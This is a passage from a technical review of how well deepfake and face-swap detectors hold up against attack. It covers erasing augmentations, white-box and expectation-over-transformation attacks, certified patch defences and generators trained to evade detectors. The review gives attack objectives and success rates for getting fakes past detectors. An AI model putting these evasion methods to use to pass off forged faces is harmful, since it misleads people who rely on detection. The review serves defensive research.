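where the sum runs over the training images x and the maximum over every change δ that alters no pixel value by more than ε. At each step, the training program attacks the current network to approximate the maximum, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, ε is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Erasing seemed a promising addition because adversarial training overfits badly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) followed a network through training on CIFAR-10. Its error on attacked test pictures fell to 43.2% partway through and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while its loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on pictures held out from training.

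Cutout did not improve on early stopping. With a smaller network, Rice and colleagues got an error of 46.9% from early stopping, compared with 48.8% at the end of training with cutout at its best square size. The lowest error at any point in training was 46.7% both with and without cutout. Other square sizes did worse, because small squares failed to prevent the overfitting and large ones made the training task too hard.

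Cutout can also make a network easier to fool. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, added it to the adversarial training of a small network, ResNet-20, and accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 42.13% to 36.49%. When they attacked each training image first and erased part of it afterwards, accuracy fell to 27.61%. Erasing after the attack removes some of the attacker's changes, so the network trains on weaker attacks.

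Huang and colleagues argue that cutout does harm because it removes some of the broad, smooth (low-frequency) content that adversarially trained networks mostly rely on. A simpler explanation is that the task had become too hard for such a small network. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 74.91% to 70.10%, which suggests that the network was struggling to learn at all. *AROID* (2023), which proposes a way of choosing augmentations during training, describes a general trade-off in which harder training pictures reduce overfitting, but lower both accuracy and robustness once they are too hard for the network to fit.

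The first clear success came from changing another part of the training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, kept a running average of the network's parameters,

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

with τ just below 1, and tested the averaged network θ′ in place of the final one. With averaging and ordinary cropping, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures was 54.44%. With averaging and CutMix it was 57.50%. Cutout helped too, though less. Without averaging, the best accuracy with either method was about the same as with cropping alone, which agrees with the earlier negative result.

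Averaging is rather like a vote among versions of the network from different points in training. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions from one CutMix run on 10,000 test pictures. Their overall accuracy was nearly equal, but each made about 888 mistakes that neither of the other two made. Combining versions removes some of these mistakes, provided the later versions are no worse than the earlier ones. CutMix kept them equally good, but Cutout still let the network overfit, so the average included versions that had begun to get worse.

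A cutout picture may also be too similar to the original to teach the network much. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues looked for the closest match to each augmented picture among the training pictures, the test pictures and the other augmented pictures. The closest match was a training picture for 94% of cutout pictures and 84% of CutMix pictures. Ideally, training and test pictures would be the closest match equally often.

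This gain is much more credible than the one-step result. Over ten training runs, the standard deviation was 0.39 points with cropping and 0.24 with CutMix, far smaller than the three-point difference. Rebuffi and colleagues used a mixture of strong multi-step attacks and checked for obfuscated gradients. The attacks seem to have worked properly, because a gradient-free attack found no further mistakes and accuracy fell steadily as the cap on the changes rose.

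Liu later found a benefit from random erasing itself, without averaging. The size of the benefit depended on the loss function and on when Liu measured it. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 pictures that the network classified correctly under AutoAttack:

| Loss and moment of measurement | No erasing | Random erasing |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, best moment | 47.88 | 47.55 |
| Log loss, end of training | 41.07 | 45.52 |
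| Squared loss, best moment | 48.43 | 49.75 |
| Squared loss, end of training | 44.73 | 47.39 |

With the usual log loss, erasing added more than four points at the end of training but nothing at the best point in training. This matches what Rice and colleagues found, and it means a developer who stops early gains nothing from erasing. With a squared loss, which measures the distance between the network's probabilities and the correct label, erasing added 1.3 points even at the best point. Liu suggests that overconfidence on attacked pictures drives robust overfitting. The squared loss may put less pressure on the network to memorise its hardest examples, because it is bounded, while the log loss grows without limit on a confident mistake. But 1.3 points is a small improvement, and one comparison is not enough to establish it.

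Whether erasing helps also depends on the amount of training data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added a million generated pictures to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Without them, accuracy under AutoAttack fell about nine points from its peak by the end of training. With them, the drop disappeared and peak accuracy rose from 54.37% to 63.35%. With no drop left to prevent, erasing no longer helped. Cutout gave 63.30%, and CutMix was slightly harmful at 62.81%. Rebuffi and colleagues saw something similar when they added 500,000 real pictures, where CutMix lowered a smaller network's accuracy by one point and raised a larger one's by 0.7.

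The conflicting results can therefore be reconciled reasonably well. Erasing can help when the network is large enough to overfit, data are scarce, and the rest of the training allows reduced overfitting to improve predictions. Even then, it adds only one to three points, and nearly all of the network's robustness comes from adversarial training.

Face-swap detectors may meet the condition about data, since their datasets contain many images of few people, but the results may not carry over directly. A random cut can remove all the forged pixels from a fake, as it can in ordinary training. CutMix can also paste a piece of one real face onto another, which closely resembles a crude face swap, and label the result real. A developer would probably have to restrict the pasting, for example to pairs in which one image is fake, and the three-point gain might not remain after such a change.

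### The first white-box attacks on detectors

Attacks on fake-image detectors began to appear in 2020. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) mainly studied a detector of wholly generated images. Such images are in one respect easier to detect than face swaps, because every pixel is fake. The detector's developers had trained it on 720,000 images, half of them real, and blurred and compressed training images to make it more robust. This made it robust to ordinary damage, and its AUC stayed above 0.94 on blurred and compressed images from many generators.

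The training did not protect the detector against a deliberate attack. Carlini and Farid's white-box attacker looked for the smallest change that would make a fake pass as real, and could alter each colour value by no more than one level out of 255. This lowered the AUC to 0.0005, almost completely reversing the correct ranking of real and fake images. Altering 1% of the pixels let half the fakes pass, and altering 4% let about 90% pass. The attack could also make real images look fake, but doing so for half of them required altering nearly 7% of the pixels.

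The experiment used blurring and compression rather than erasing, but these are augmentations of the same general kind. Training with them protected the detector against blurring and compression but gave it almost no protection against changes nobody could see. Training on erased faces could easily have the same limitation.

Carlini and Farid also optimised a single square patch, covering about 1% of the image, to make any fake pass as real. Placing it in a corner lowered the detector's AUC from 0.966 to 0.085. In a linear detector with its weight spread evenly over the image, changing 1% of the evidence from 1 to −1 would lower the score only from 1 to 0.98. A patch can therefore influence a real network far more than its area suggests, and the advantage of detector B may be much smaller than in the example. It is not known how much of that influence erasing would remove, because the developers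 had not trained this detector with it.

Another of Carlini and Farid's measurements suggests that results on ordinary pictures overstate how robust detectors are. An attacker must make a change more than 16 times as large to bring an ImageNet classifier down to chance performance as to do the same to a detector with the same architecture. When they averaged the changes that fooled the detector, they found a regular pattern aligned with the 8×8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had learned a compression artefact in its training data. Erasing a rectangle from training images would not discourage a detector from using such a cue, because the cue would remain in the rest of the image.

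Hussain and colleagues attacked detectors of manipulated faces, including face swaps. Two of these, XceptionNet and MesoNet, judge single frames. The third was a network that judges seven frames at a time, and had come third in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The fakes came from FaceForensics++ for the single-frame detectors and from DFDC for the third. The attacker changed the cropped face in each frame, under a cap on every pixel, and aimed to reduce

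max(Z_fake − Z_real, 0)

to zero, where Z_fake and Z_real are the network's raw outputs for the two labels. The expression reaches zero as soon as the output for "real" is at least as high as the output for "fake".

On uncompressed video, the attack succeeded 99.05% of the time on average. Ordinary video compression could undo the changes, but Hussain and colleagues then used expectation over transformation, with blurred, noisy, shifted and resized copies of the face. The resulting fakes could survive compression, so a platform that compresses every upload cannot count on that to remove an attack. In a later test of 60 detectors, white-box attacks still almost always succeeded.

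None of this isolates the effect of erasing. A direct test would apply equally strong attacks to two face-swap detectors that differ only in whether parts of their training faces were erased. Carlini and Farid did not vary erasing. Neither did Hussain and colleagues, who chose the third-placed challenge entry instead of the winner, which was trained on partly erased faces. Das and colleagues did train matched pairs of detectors, as did Cheng and colleagues, but both groups tested them on ordinary fakes. The test would be more informative with multi-step attacks that include both dense perturbations and patches, since the linear example predicts a difference only for patches. It would also separate the effect of training from that of masks applied at test time, which change what the attacker has to defeat.

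## Does hiding random parts of the image at test time stop an informed attacker?

Hiding random parts of the image can stop an attack designed for the full image, but an attacker who knows how the detector chooses its masks can design for those too. If the attacker can change only a small patch, however, a defender who hides parts of the image in the right way can prove that no patch up to a given size will change the verdict on certain images. That proof is of little use against face swaps, because whoever makes one can change the whole image.

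### Scoring several masked copies

To use random masking at test time, a detector draws n masks, M₁ to Mₙ, hides a different part of the image with each, and scores every copy. It can then average the scores:

S(x) = (1/n) Σ s(Mᵢ ⊙ x + (1 − Mᵢ) ⊙ fill)

where s is the fake score of a single copy. Alternatively, each copy can cast a vote for "real" or "fake", and the majority decides. More masks give a steadier result, but each one costs another pass through the network.

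An attack on the full image often only barely gets it past the detector, because the attack stops as soon as the image is classified as real. A mask that hides slightly more of the attack's changes than of the forgery's traces can then push the score back over the threshold. The attack may also depend on how the network combines altered pixels from different parts of the face, and a mask disrupts those combinations.

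Video compression can also undo an attack, and it gives an idea of how large the effect can be. It cut the success rate of Hussain and colleagues' white-box attack on XceptionNet from 99.85% to 58.46% of frames.

### Attacking the average

An informed attacker can aim at the average score instead of the score of the full image. The task is then to find the permitted change δ that minimises

E_M [ s(M ⊙ (x + δ) + (1 − M) ⊙ fill) ]

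where E_M is the average over all the masks the detector might draw. This is expectation over transformation, with masks as the random changes. There are usually too many possible masks to try them all, so the attack works with a random sample. The gradient of the sample's average score is the average of the gradients for the individual masks, and it points towards changes that work for most masks.

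Hussain and colleagues used this objective, with blurring, resizing and similar changes in place of masks, to make fakes that still fool detectors after compression. The table gives the percentage of attacked frames (seven-frame sequences for the last detector) that passed as real after compression.

| Detector | Ordinary white-box attack | With expectation over transformation |
|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | 58.46 | 98.23 |
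| MesoNet | 92.72 | 99.50 |
| Seven-frame network | 77.67 | 100.00 |

The random changes in the attack did not include compression, so an attacker may need only a rough idea of what the defender will do to the image.

On XceptionNet, the more robust attack made changes that were on average more than three times as large as those of the ordinary attack. When the changes were equal in size, 84.96% of compressed frames passed with expectation over transformation and 74.69% without it, so much of the improvement in the table came from making larger changes. Random masks might also force an attacker to make larger changes. These experiments can't show how much larger, because blurring and resizing only degrade pixels, whereas a mask removes them completely.

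### Why masking need not change the verdict

A linear detector shows why an attack can survive masking. Suppose the detector scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels and calls it fake if the score is above 0. A fake scores 4 before the attack. The attacker's changes add −6, so the unmasked attacked image scores −2 and passes as real.

Now the defender replaces a random quarter of the pixels with a neutral value that adds nothing to the score. On average, three quarters of the evidence and three quarters of the attack remain:

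0.75 × 4 = 3

0.75 × (−6) = −4.5

If the defender hides a random share q of the pixels, the fake's expected score is −2(1 − q). Hiding a quarter of them gives −1.5, so the fake still passes. The expected score stays below zero for any q short of 1, because masking weakens the attack and the evidence of the swap by the same proportion.

This example assumes that the evidence and the attack are both spread evenly over the image, so every masked copy scores about −1.5. If either is uneven, the scores vary between copies. Their average is still −1.5 as long as every pixel is equally likely to be hidden, but the votes may change.

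Suppose each quarter of the image contains 1 point of evidence, but the whole attack is in one quarter. The defender makes four copies of the image and either hides a different quarter in each or shows only one quarter in each.

| Part of the image shown in each copy | Scores of the four copies | Average | Votes for "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 3, −3, −3, −3 | −1.5 | 1 of 4 |
| One quarter | −5, 1, 1, 1 | −0.5 | 3 of 4 |

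Showing the detector one quarter of the image at a time and counting the four votes catches the fake, because the attack is very strong where it is present but can spoil only one vote. Averaging the four scores fails because one extreme score outweighs the other three.

An attacker who can change every pixel can also defeat the vote. If the attacker spreads the attack evenly, each quarter has 1 point of evidence and −1.5 points of attack, so all four copies score −0.5 and vote "real".

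A defender could also hide some areas more often than others. If the masks hid the attacked quarter 60% of the time, the average effect of the attack would shrink to −2.4, while the evidence would still average 3, so the detector would catch the fake. But an informed attacker knows which areas the masks hide most often and can put the changes elsewhere.

A real network may also react to the mask itself. If blank areas were rare in its training data, they may raise or lower its scores for both real and fake images. Training on partly erased faces should reduce this problem, so it is useful to combine with masking at test time, even if the training gives little protection on its own.

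### Proving that a patch cannot win

Certified defences use the voting idea to prove that, for some images, no patch up to a given size can change the result, whatever the patch contains and wherever the attacker puts it. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence, so testing it doesn't require inventing the strongest adaptive attack.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) improved on a method that showed the network randomly scattered pixels and hid the rest. Scattered pixels are a poor choice against patches. If the network receives four scattered pixels from an 8×8 image, the chance that at least one of them lies inside a given 3×3 patch is 46%, compared with 25% if the four pixels form a 2×2 block.

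Scattered pixels also allow too many combinations to check. On small images of handwritten digits, the earlier method kept 45 of 784 pixels, which it could choose in about 4 × 10⁷³ ways, so it had to rely on a random sample. Levine and Feizi's most successful version shows the network one vertical band at a time. There are few enough bands for the network to classify them all, so the count is exact and involves no randomness. This is why the method is called "derandomised smoothing".

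Take an image 224 pixels wide and bands 19 pixels wide. A band can start at any pixel column (wrapping round at the edge), so there are 224 bands and each has one vote. A band touches a patch if it starts at one of the patch's own columns or at one of the 18 columns before it. In general, a patch of width m touches at most

Δ = m + s − 1

bands of width s. A patch 22 pixels wide, which covers about 1% of a square image of this size, therefore touches at most 22 + 19 − 1 = 40 bands. Each vote that changes sides reduces the lead by two, since the leader loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. The patch can thus reduce the lead by at most 80, and it cannot overturn a lead of more than 80 votes.

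Suppose the detector labels 160 bands of a fake image "fake" and 64 "real", a lead of 96. If the attacker flips all 40 bands that the patch can affect, "fake" still wins 120 to 104. If the vote starts at 150 to 74, the lead is only 76, and the same attack could produce a 114 to 110 majority for "real". The proof does not cover this second image, though there might be no patch that actually changes its result.

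Hiding parts of the image lowers accuracy because the network has to recognise things from the narrow strips that remain. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) reduced this loss in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* by using a vision transformer, which divides a picture into tiles and can drop the hidden ones, while a convolutional network has to process the blank area too.

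*PatchCleanser*, a later method by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), keeps most of the picture visible. It uses a set of masks, 36 in the main experiments, arranged so that at least one completely covers any patch of the expected size. In the first round, it classifies the picture under each mask. If all the results agree, it returns that label.

If the labels disagree, the method keeps each mask that gave a minority label in place and adds each mask in the set in turn as a second cover. If all the resulting labels agree, which indicates that the first mask had removed the patch, the method returns that label. If no minority label passes this check, it returns the majority label.

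An attacker can add a patch to a fake that makes the detector label it "real". Most masks leave the patch visible, so the detector labels most of the masked copies "real". At least one mask covers the patch, and the detector labels that copy "fake". Adding a second mask to that copy doesn't change the label, because the patch is already hidden, so the method returns "fake". Xiang and colleagues prove that this works for any patch the masks can cover, provided the detector would label the unpatched fake correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, a developer can check this condition by classifying 666 masked versions of each test image.

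The table compares the methods on ImageNet against a square patch that covers 2% of the picture. Certified accuracy is the percentage of pictures that a method classifies correctly, with a proof that no such patch can change the classification.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing, as first published | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| Derandomised smoothing, ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 18.3 |
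| Derandomised smoothing, vision transformer | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| *PatchCleanser*, vision transformer | 83.9 | 62.1 |

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, describes *PatchCleanser* as the best certified patch defence for single-label classifiers.

The double-masking guarantee depends on a correct estimate of the patch's size and shape. When Xiang and colleagues let the attacker use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images fell from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two separate 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch.

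Face-swap detection might allow a simpler rule, like the one in Minority Reports, an earlier defence that Xiang and colleagues compare with their own. It also moves a mask over the picture, but it only raises an alarm when it suspects a patch. An attacker can set off the alarm at will, but this weakness would matter less here because someone trying to pass off a fake doesn't want to set it off. However, a detector that raises more alarms will also flag more real images by mistake. Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of 74.3%, but only about 60% when tuned to keep ordinary accuracy at about 84%.

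### When the attacker controls the whole image

The guarantees disappear as the altered area grows. With 19-pixel bands, a patch 96 pixels wide touches 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 bands, so a safe lead would have to exceed 2 × 114 = 228 votes, but there are only 224. Xiang and colleagues found that the certified accuracy of derandomised smoothing had fallen to zero at this patch size. *PatchCleanser* still has 20.5% certified accuracy against a larger patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture.

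A face swap usually replaces a larger area than that. Detectors work on a tight crop of the face, so the generated part can easily take up more than half the width of the image. The attacker can also alter the rest of the frame before publishing it. Every band then contains altered pixels, so the attacker can influence all 224 votes. Double masking also fails, because a mask that covered the whole attack would leave nothing to classify. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes a milder version of this criticism, noting that assumptions about patch size and placement do not always hold in practice.

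Levine and Feizi tested their own defence outside its guarantee, on 500 images from CIFAR-10. Because the defence counts votes for discrete labels, which give no useful gradient, they attacked a version that used smooth scores instead. The defence was much more robust than an undefended network against patches, but somewhat less accurate against dense perturbations, which can change every pixel.

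A certificate guarantees that certain changes to a correctly classified image won't make the detector misclassify it. It doesn't cover a new face swap that the detector would have missed anyway. An attacker who trains the generator against the detector produces such fakes and doesn't need to patch an old one.

These studies used ordinary pictures. Face swaps may also be harder to detect from narrow bands, because a band can miss all traces of the forgery.

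### Fixed masks inside the network

In *Random Mask*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020) removed randomly chosen neurons from the network's early layers instead of hiding parts of the image. They chose the neurons before training and left the same ones out during training and testing. Each of the network's filters could then respond to a feature at only some positions, which they hoped would make the network more sensitive to how features are arranged. Because the mask is fixed, nothing is random at test time, so a white-box attacker can use ordinary gradients.

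In the first results, the masked network correctly classified 90.30% of CIFAR-10 images that a multi-step attack had altered to fool a different, undefended network. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 7.56% of them correctly, and a well-known network with adversarial training classified 86.00% correctly. The masked network was also more accurate than the adversarially trained one on unaltered images, at 90.08% against 87.30%.

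White-box attacks gave a very different result. The table shows the percentage of pictures that a version with 70% of its early neurons removed still classified correctly. The limits are on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Random Mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.33 | 91.83 |
| 2 | 24.26 | 49.30 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 19.88 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 3.28 |

Random Mask clearly helped against the smallest changes, but at the standard limit of 8 it protected about one picture in thirty. The attack at that limit took only ten steps, so a longer one might have left even fewer pictures protected.

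Luo and colleagues argue that many of the successful attacks also fool people, because they change what the picture appears to show. But their published CIFAR-10 examples allow changes of up to 16 or 32 levels, two to four times the limit at which the defence had already failed. Even if the argument were right, it would not help a face-swap detector, because the attacker wants a fake that also fools people.

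Keeping the choice of neurons secret did not help either. In a test with a one-step attack, the defended network classified about 49% of pictures correctly when the attacker used an ordinary network to create the attack. This fell to about 23% when the attacker used another Random Mask network, and whether the two networks had the same neurons removed made almost no difference. The attacker needed to know the type of defence, but not which neurons were removed. The first results were so good partly because the attacker had used a network without the defence.

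### Dividing the evidence among several models

*D4*, by Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022), hides frequencies instead of regions. An image's frequencies describe its content at different scales, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. *D4* divides them among four models without overlap, giving each model a similar share of the frequencies most open to attack. It trains each model on attacked images and combines their outputs by voting. It is designed to detect wholly generated images, not face swaps.

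Hiding random parts of the image works only if each part contains enough evidence to identify a fake. Hooda and colleagues found that a simple detector could still do well with about 6% of the frequencies, chosen at random, but not with a small random selection of pixels. Hiding regions of a face may therefore not give the same benefit.

Their mathematical argument counts the independent directions in which an attacker can change an image and succeed. For one model, the number is approximately

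k = ε²‖g‖² / γ²

where ε is the overall size of the change, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and γ is the increase in loss needed for a mistake. Now suppose there are n similar models, with no shared frequencies, and an image passes only if it fools all of them. A change that fools one model does nothing to the others, so the attacker has to divide the effort, and k falls by a factor of n. If one model has 100 such directions, four models together have 25.

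By the same formula, the smallest change that fools all four detectors is twice as large as the smallest that fools one, so the attack is harder to find but still possible. This compares the group with a single member, which uses only a quarter of the frequencies. It does not prove that the group is safer than one detector that uses all of them.

That second comparison comes from experiments in which Hooda and colleagues ran six black-box attacks on generated pictures of bedrooms, using 100 images and up to 50,000 queries for each. The most successful attack got 28% of the fakes past *D4*. The figure was 93% against a single model with all the frequencies and the same kind of training, and every other detector in the comparison also missed more than 90% of the fakes under at least one attack. The protection carried over to generated faces, even though *D4* had trained only on bedrooms. Across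 fakes from three generators, the same attack succeeded between 0% and 28% of the time.

In exchange, *D4* lost some ordinary performance. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks fakes above real images, was 93%, compared with 98% for the single model.

Hooda and colleagues leave a white-box attack on their full fake-image detector, *D4*, to future work. They describe one of their tests as adaptive. It removes telltale peaks from the frequencies of a fake, and *D4*'s average precision barely changed, at 92%. But this attack targets frequency-based detectors in general and was not designed around *D4*'s division of the frequencies among four models. A white-box attacker could optimise against all four models together and would not need expectation over transformation, because each model's set of frequencies is fixed.

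In an additional experiment on CIFAR-10, a four-part version of the method classified 59.8% of pictures correctly under a gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by one level. Accuracy fell to 1.2% at four levels and to zero at eight. Hooda and colleagues suspect that pictures of animals and vehicles lack the repeated evidence the method depends on. They may be right, and the deepfake version might do better, but nobody can tell from black-box results alone.

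### A recent detector with random views

*Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (Fatima, Khan and Behzad, 2025) describes a detector that also uses random views. At test time it makes three slightly different versions of each image by varying the crop and size, the brightness curve and the JPEG compression, then averages their raw scores. It does not hide any part of the face, but as with random masks, the attacker cannot know in advance which versions the detector will score.

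Training uses six kinds of edit that might conceal a forgery, including recompression, slight warping, smoothing along the seam, and removing noise and then adding artificial grain. For each training image, the program tries three of these and trains on whichever gives the highest loss. The test used 118 real and 122 fake faces, along with edited copies of each.

The AUC was 1.00 on the original images and on all six kinds of edit. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy was lowest on images with added grain, at 94.17%. A stricter threshold, chosen on separate validation images, raised the lowest accuracy for any kind of edit to 99.17%, or two mistakes in 240.

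These results are good for ordinary editing, but they provide little evidence about an informed attacker. The test edits were the same six kinds used in training, and none was optimised to lower this detector's score. Choosing the worst of three ready-made edits is also a much weaker search than following a gradient. The AUC was perfect throughout, so it cannot show how much the random views contributed. Fatima and colleagues credit these views with more reliable confidence scores, which is a useful benefit but a different one from resisting attack.

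An adaptive test would optimise each fake against the detector's average score over its own random views. Hussain and colleagues' attack uses random shifts and resizing, which are similar to the changes used here. Until someone runs that kind of attack on this detector, its perfect AUC is evidence only of robustness to six familiar kinds of editing.

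## Can a generator be trained to defeat the detector?

Researchers have trained image generators to produce fakes that a fixed detector scores as much more real, and the same approach should work for face swaps. It is much less clear whether such fakes would still pass if the defender retrained the detector. Nearly all the evidence concerns wholly generated or edited images, and none isolates the effect of erasing.

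### Changing the image or changing the generator

An attacker who alters finished fakes has to search for a new change δ for each one, usually with a limit on how much each pixel can change. An attacker who trains a detector-guided generator instead adjusts the generator's parameters, φ, until its images get low fake scores. After that, each new swap takes no more computation than an ordinary one. Individual pixels have no limit because there is no earlier image to stay close to, so the generator can render the skin, teeth or seam differently as long as the result still looks like a photograph of the right person.

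A perturbation leaves the traces of forgery in place and adds changes that outweigh them in the detector's score. A generator can instead learn to leave fewer traces, which would improve the fake, but it can also learn to add the same misleading pattern to every image. Both lower the score, so a low score alone is not evidence that the fake has improved.

### The training objective

Let G_φ(s, t) be the image that the generator makes from source face s and target frame t, and let p be the detector's fake score for an image. Training looks for the φ that gives the lowest average, over many pairs of s and t, of

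−ln(1 − p(G_φ(s, t))) + λR + μI

The first part, the detector term, is the ordinary log loss with the label switched to "real". It equals 3.00 when the detector gives the fake a score of 0.95, 0.69 at a score of 0.5, and 0.05 at a score of 0.05. R penalizes unrealistic images, and I penalizes loss of the source's identity. The weights λ and μ set how much these penalties count.

In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) use this detector term to adjust a text-to-image model. A fixed image-recognition network extracts features from the adjusted generator's picture and from the picture the original generator makes with the same text and random noise. Their penalty, R, is the squared distance between the two sets of features. Without it, an automatic score for image quality and match to the text was only 0.01, compared with 4.37 in their main experiments.

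A text-to-image model has no source face, so their objective has no I. For a face swap, a natural choice is

I = 1 − cos(e(G_φ(s, t)), e(s))

where e is the code that a face-recognition network gives a face. I is near zero when the network would take the swapped face and the source for the same person.

### Adding the masks

If the defender hides random parts of the image at test time, the attacker can replace the detector term with its average over the masks:

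E_M [ −ln(1 − p(M ⊙ G_φ(s, t) + (1 − M) ⊙ fill)) ] + λR + μI

This applies expectation over transformation to the generator's parameters instead of to a single image. It follows from the two ideas, but none of the generators described below was trained with masks. If the defender erases parts of faces only during training, the first formula applies, and erasing affects the attacker only through what the detector has learned.

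Whichever masked copy still gives the fake away contributes most to the averaged detector term. Suppose four masked copies of a swap score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their average score is 0.3, so a detector that averages its scores would already accept the image as real. But the detector term is 0.65, and the last copy accounts for almost nine tenths of it, so training continues to adjust the part of the face visible in that copy. A generator that gets the term close to zero should therefore beat both a detector that averages scores and one that counts votes.

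Erasing during training might still make the attacker's job harder. In the earlier linear example, detector A relied only on the eyes, while detector B gave equal weight to the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. A generator trained against A only has to fix the eyes, but one trained against B has to change at least three of the four features, even if it pushes each one as far as it will go. Each extra change is another chance to spoil the realism or the likeness. But B's scores also guide the generator to flaws all over the face, so a swap that passes B may be a better fake than one that passes A.

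### Frozen, updated and retrained detectors

What a successful attack proves depends on whether the detector gets a chance to respond.

A frozen detector keeps the same parameters while the generator trains against it. If the detector then accepts the fakes, it has blind spots that the generator can exploit while keeping its images plausible. That result matters to anyone who relies on the detector, but it is weak evidence about other detectors, including its own next version.

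An updated detector trains on the generator's latest images while the generator trains on the detector's latest scores. Training adjusts the generator's parameters φ to make the detector's task as hard as possible, and the detector's parameters θ to make it as easy as possible. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are trained this way, and their detector is called the discriminator. A generator that kept fooling its discriminator would have removed every trace the discriminator could learn to find.

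A GAN's discriminator is often much easier to fool than a dedicated detector. In *Making Generated Images Hard To Spot*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) trained eight detectors on real faces and on faces from three well-known GANs. The detectors' average accuracy was 95.94%, although all three GANs had been trained against a discriminator.

In the third case the generator stops changing, and the defender collects its fakes and trains the detector on them. If the fakes still pass, their traces are either gone or too faint for that kind of detector. If the retrained detector catches them, the attacker's advantage lasted only until the defender had enough examples, which could take a long time if the attacker publishes few images. The attacker can also train again on the new detector, so the result depends partly on which side trained last. For example, a generator that had beaten detector A by fixing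 the eyes would fail once retraining made A rely more on the nose, but it could then learn to fix the nose too.

### The anti-forensic generators of 2021

Early attacks of this type did not change the image generator. Zhao and Stamm trained a second network that takes a finished GAN image and returns an altered copy. Its training objective combined a detector term with the average pixel difference between the two images. The network alters finished images, as per-image attacks do, but like a trained generator it learns one general method and needs no new search for each picture.

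The table gives the percentage of fakes that passed as real, averaged over the eight detectors. PSNR measures how close the altered image is to the original. It equals 20 log₁₀(255/d), where d is the typical difference in a colour value on a 0–255 scale. d is about 0.9 at 49 decibels (dB) and about 2.5 at 40 dB, so the changes are hard to see in both cases.

| Fakes and attacker's knowledge | Passed as real | PSNR (dB) |
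|---|---|---|
| Faces, trained against the target detector | 93.66 | 48.95 |
| Faces, target detector unseen | 75.10 | 40.46 |
| Objects, trained against the target detector | 91.6 | 53.21 |
| Objects, target detector unseen | 70.30 | 41.27 |

These rates appear to include fakes that the detector had already missed before they were altered, so they slightly overstate the attack's success. One of the face detectors was only 78.26% accurate before the attack.

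Training one network for all images did not lower the attacker's success rate. A standard multi-step attack that optimised each face separately got 92.86% of faces past the detectors at about the same image quality. On objects, the separate attack succeeded only 73.67% of the time. In the object experiment, the network was trained on images from a single GAN but worked on images from six.

A related experiment allows a comparison of frozen and updated opponents. Zhao, Chen and Stamm (2021), in *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network*, attacked detectors of ordinary editing, namely added noise, blurring and median filtering (a kind of smoothing). Their generator trained against a frozen group of detectors that included the target, and at the same time against a discriminator that kept learning. They then removed one or the other. These are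 the average success rates on detectors that only decide whether an image has been edited:

| Opponents during training | Passed as unedited (%) |
|---|---|
| Updated discriminator only | 6 |
| Frozen detectors only | 83 |
| Both | 96 |

In the first row, the generator trained against a discriminator with almost the same design as the target detector, but never against the target itself. This did not teach it to fool the target, though the discriminator helped considerably once the generator also trained against the target. This kind of training is unstable, so the 6% may partly reflect a bad run.

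Across all detector types in that study, the full method succeeded 98% of the time at 54.64 dB. Against detectors whose design and training data the attacker did not know, it succeeded 76% of the time at 46.76 dB.

There is a little evidence on faces too. *Seeing is Living?* (2022) tests a face-reenactment generator, which animates a face instead of swapping it, with and without adversarial training. On one platform, adversarial training raised the share of fakes that evaded deepfake detection from 33% to 46%. The gain is modest, but the generator was trained against a discriminator that was not the platform's own detector.

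### Frozen detectors as a guide to realism

Recent work changes the image generator itself, often for reasons unrelated to evasion. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a text-to-image model to avoid the smooth, oily skin typical of generated portraits. Two frozen detectors score the model's images. Forensic-Chat looks for visible faults, and OmniAID looks for faint statistical traces. A third score rewards images that match the text.

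The method uses reinforcement learning, so it needs only the detectors' scores and not their gradients. The generator makes a batch of N images, and each image gets the reward

A = Σ (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the image's score from one judge, the mean and standard deviation are that judge's over the batch, and the sum runs over the three judges. The reward is relative, so the generator can learn even while the detector still catches everything. If four images have "real" scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 rejects them all, but the last still earns a positive reward from that judge and the first a negative one.

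Ye and colleagues tested the images on the two judges and on Effort, a detector not used in training. The table shows the images' average probability of being real, in per cent, with the model's optional rewriting of the user's text turned off.

| Detector | Original generator | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat (used in training) | 40.91 | 70.59 |
| OmniAID (used in training) | 21.32 | 37.85 |
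| Effort (not used) | 14.85 | 31.71 |

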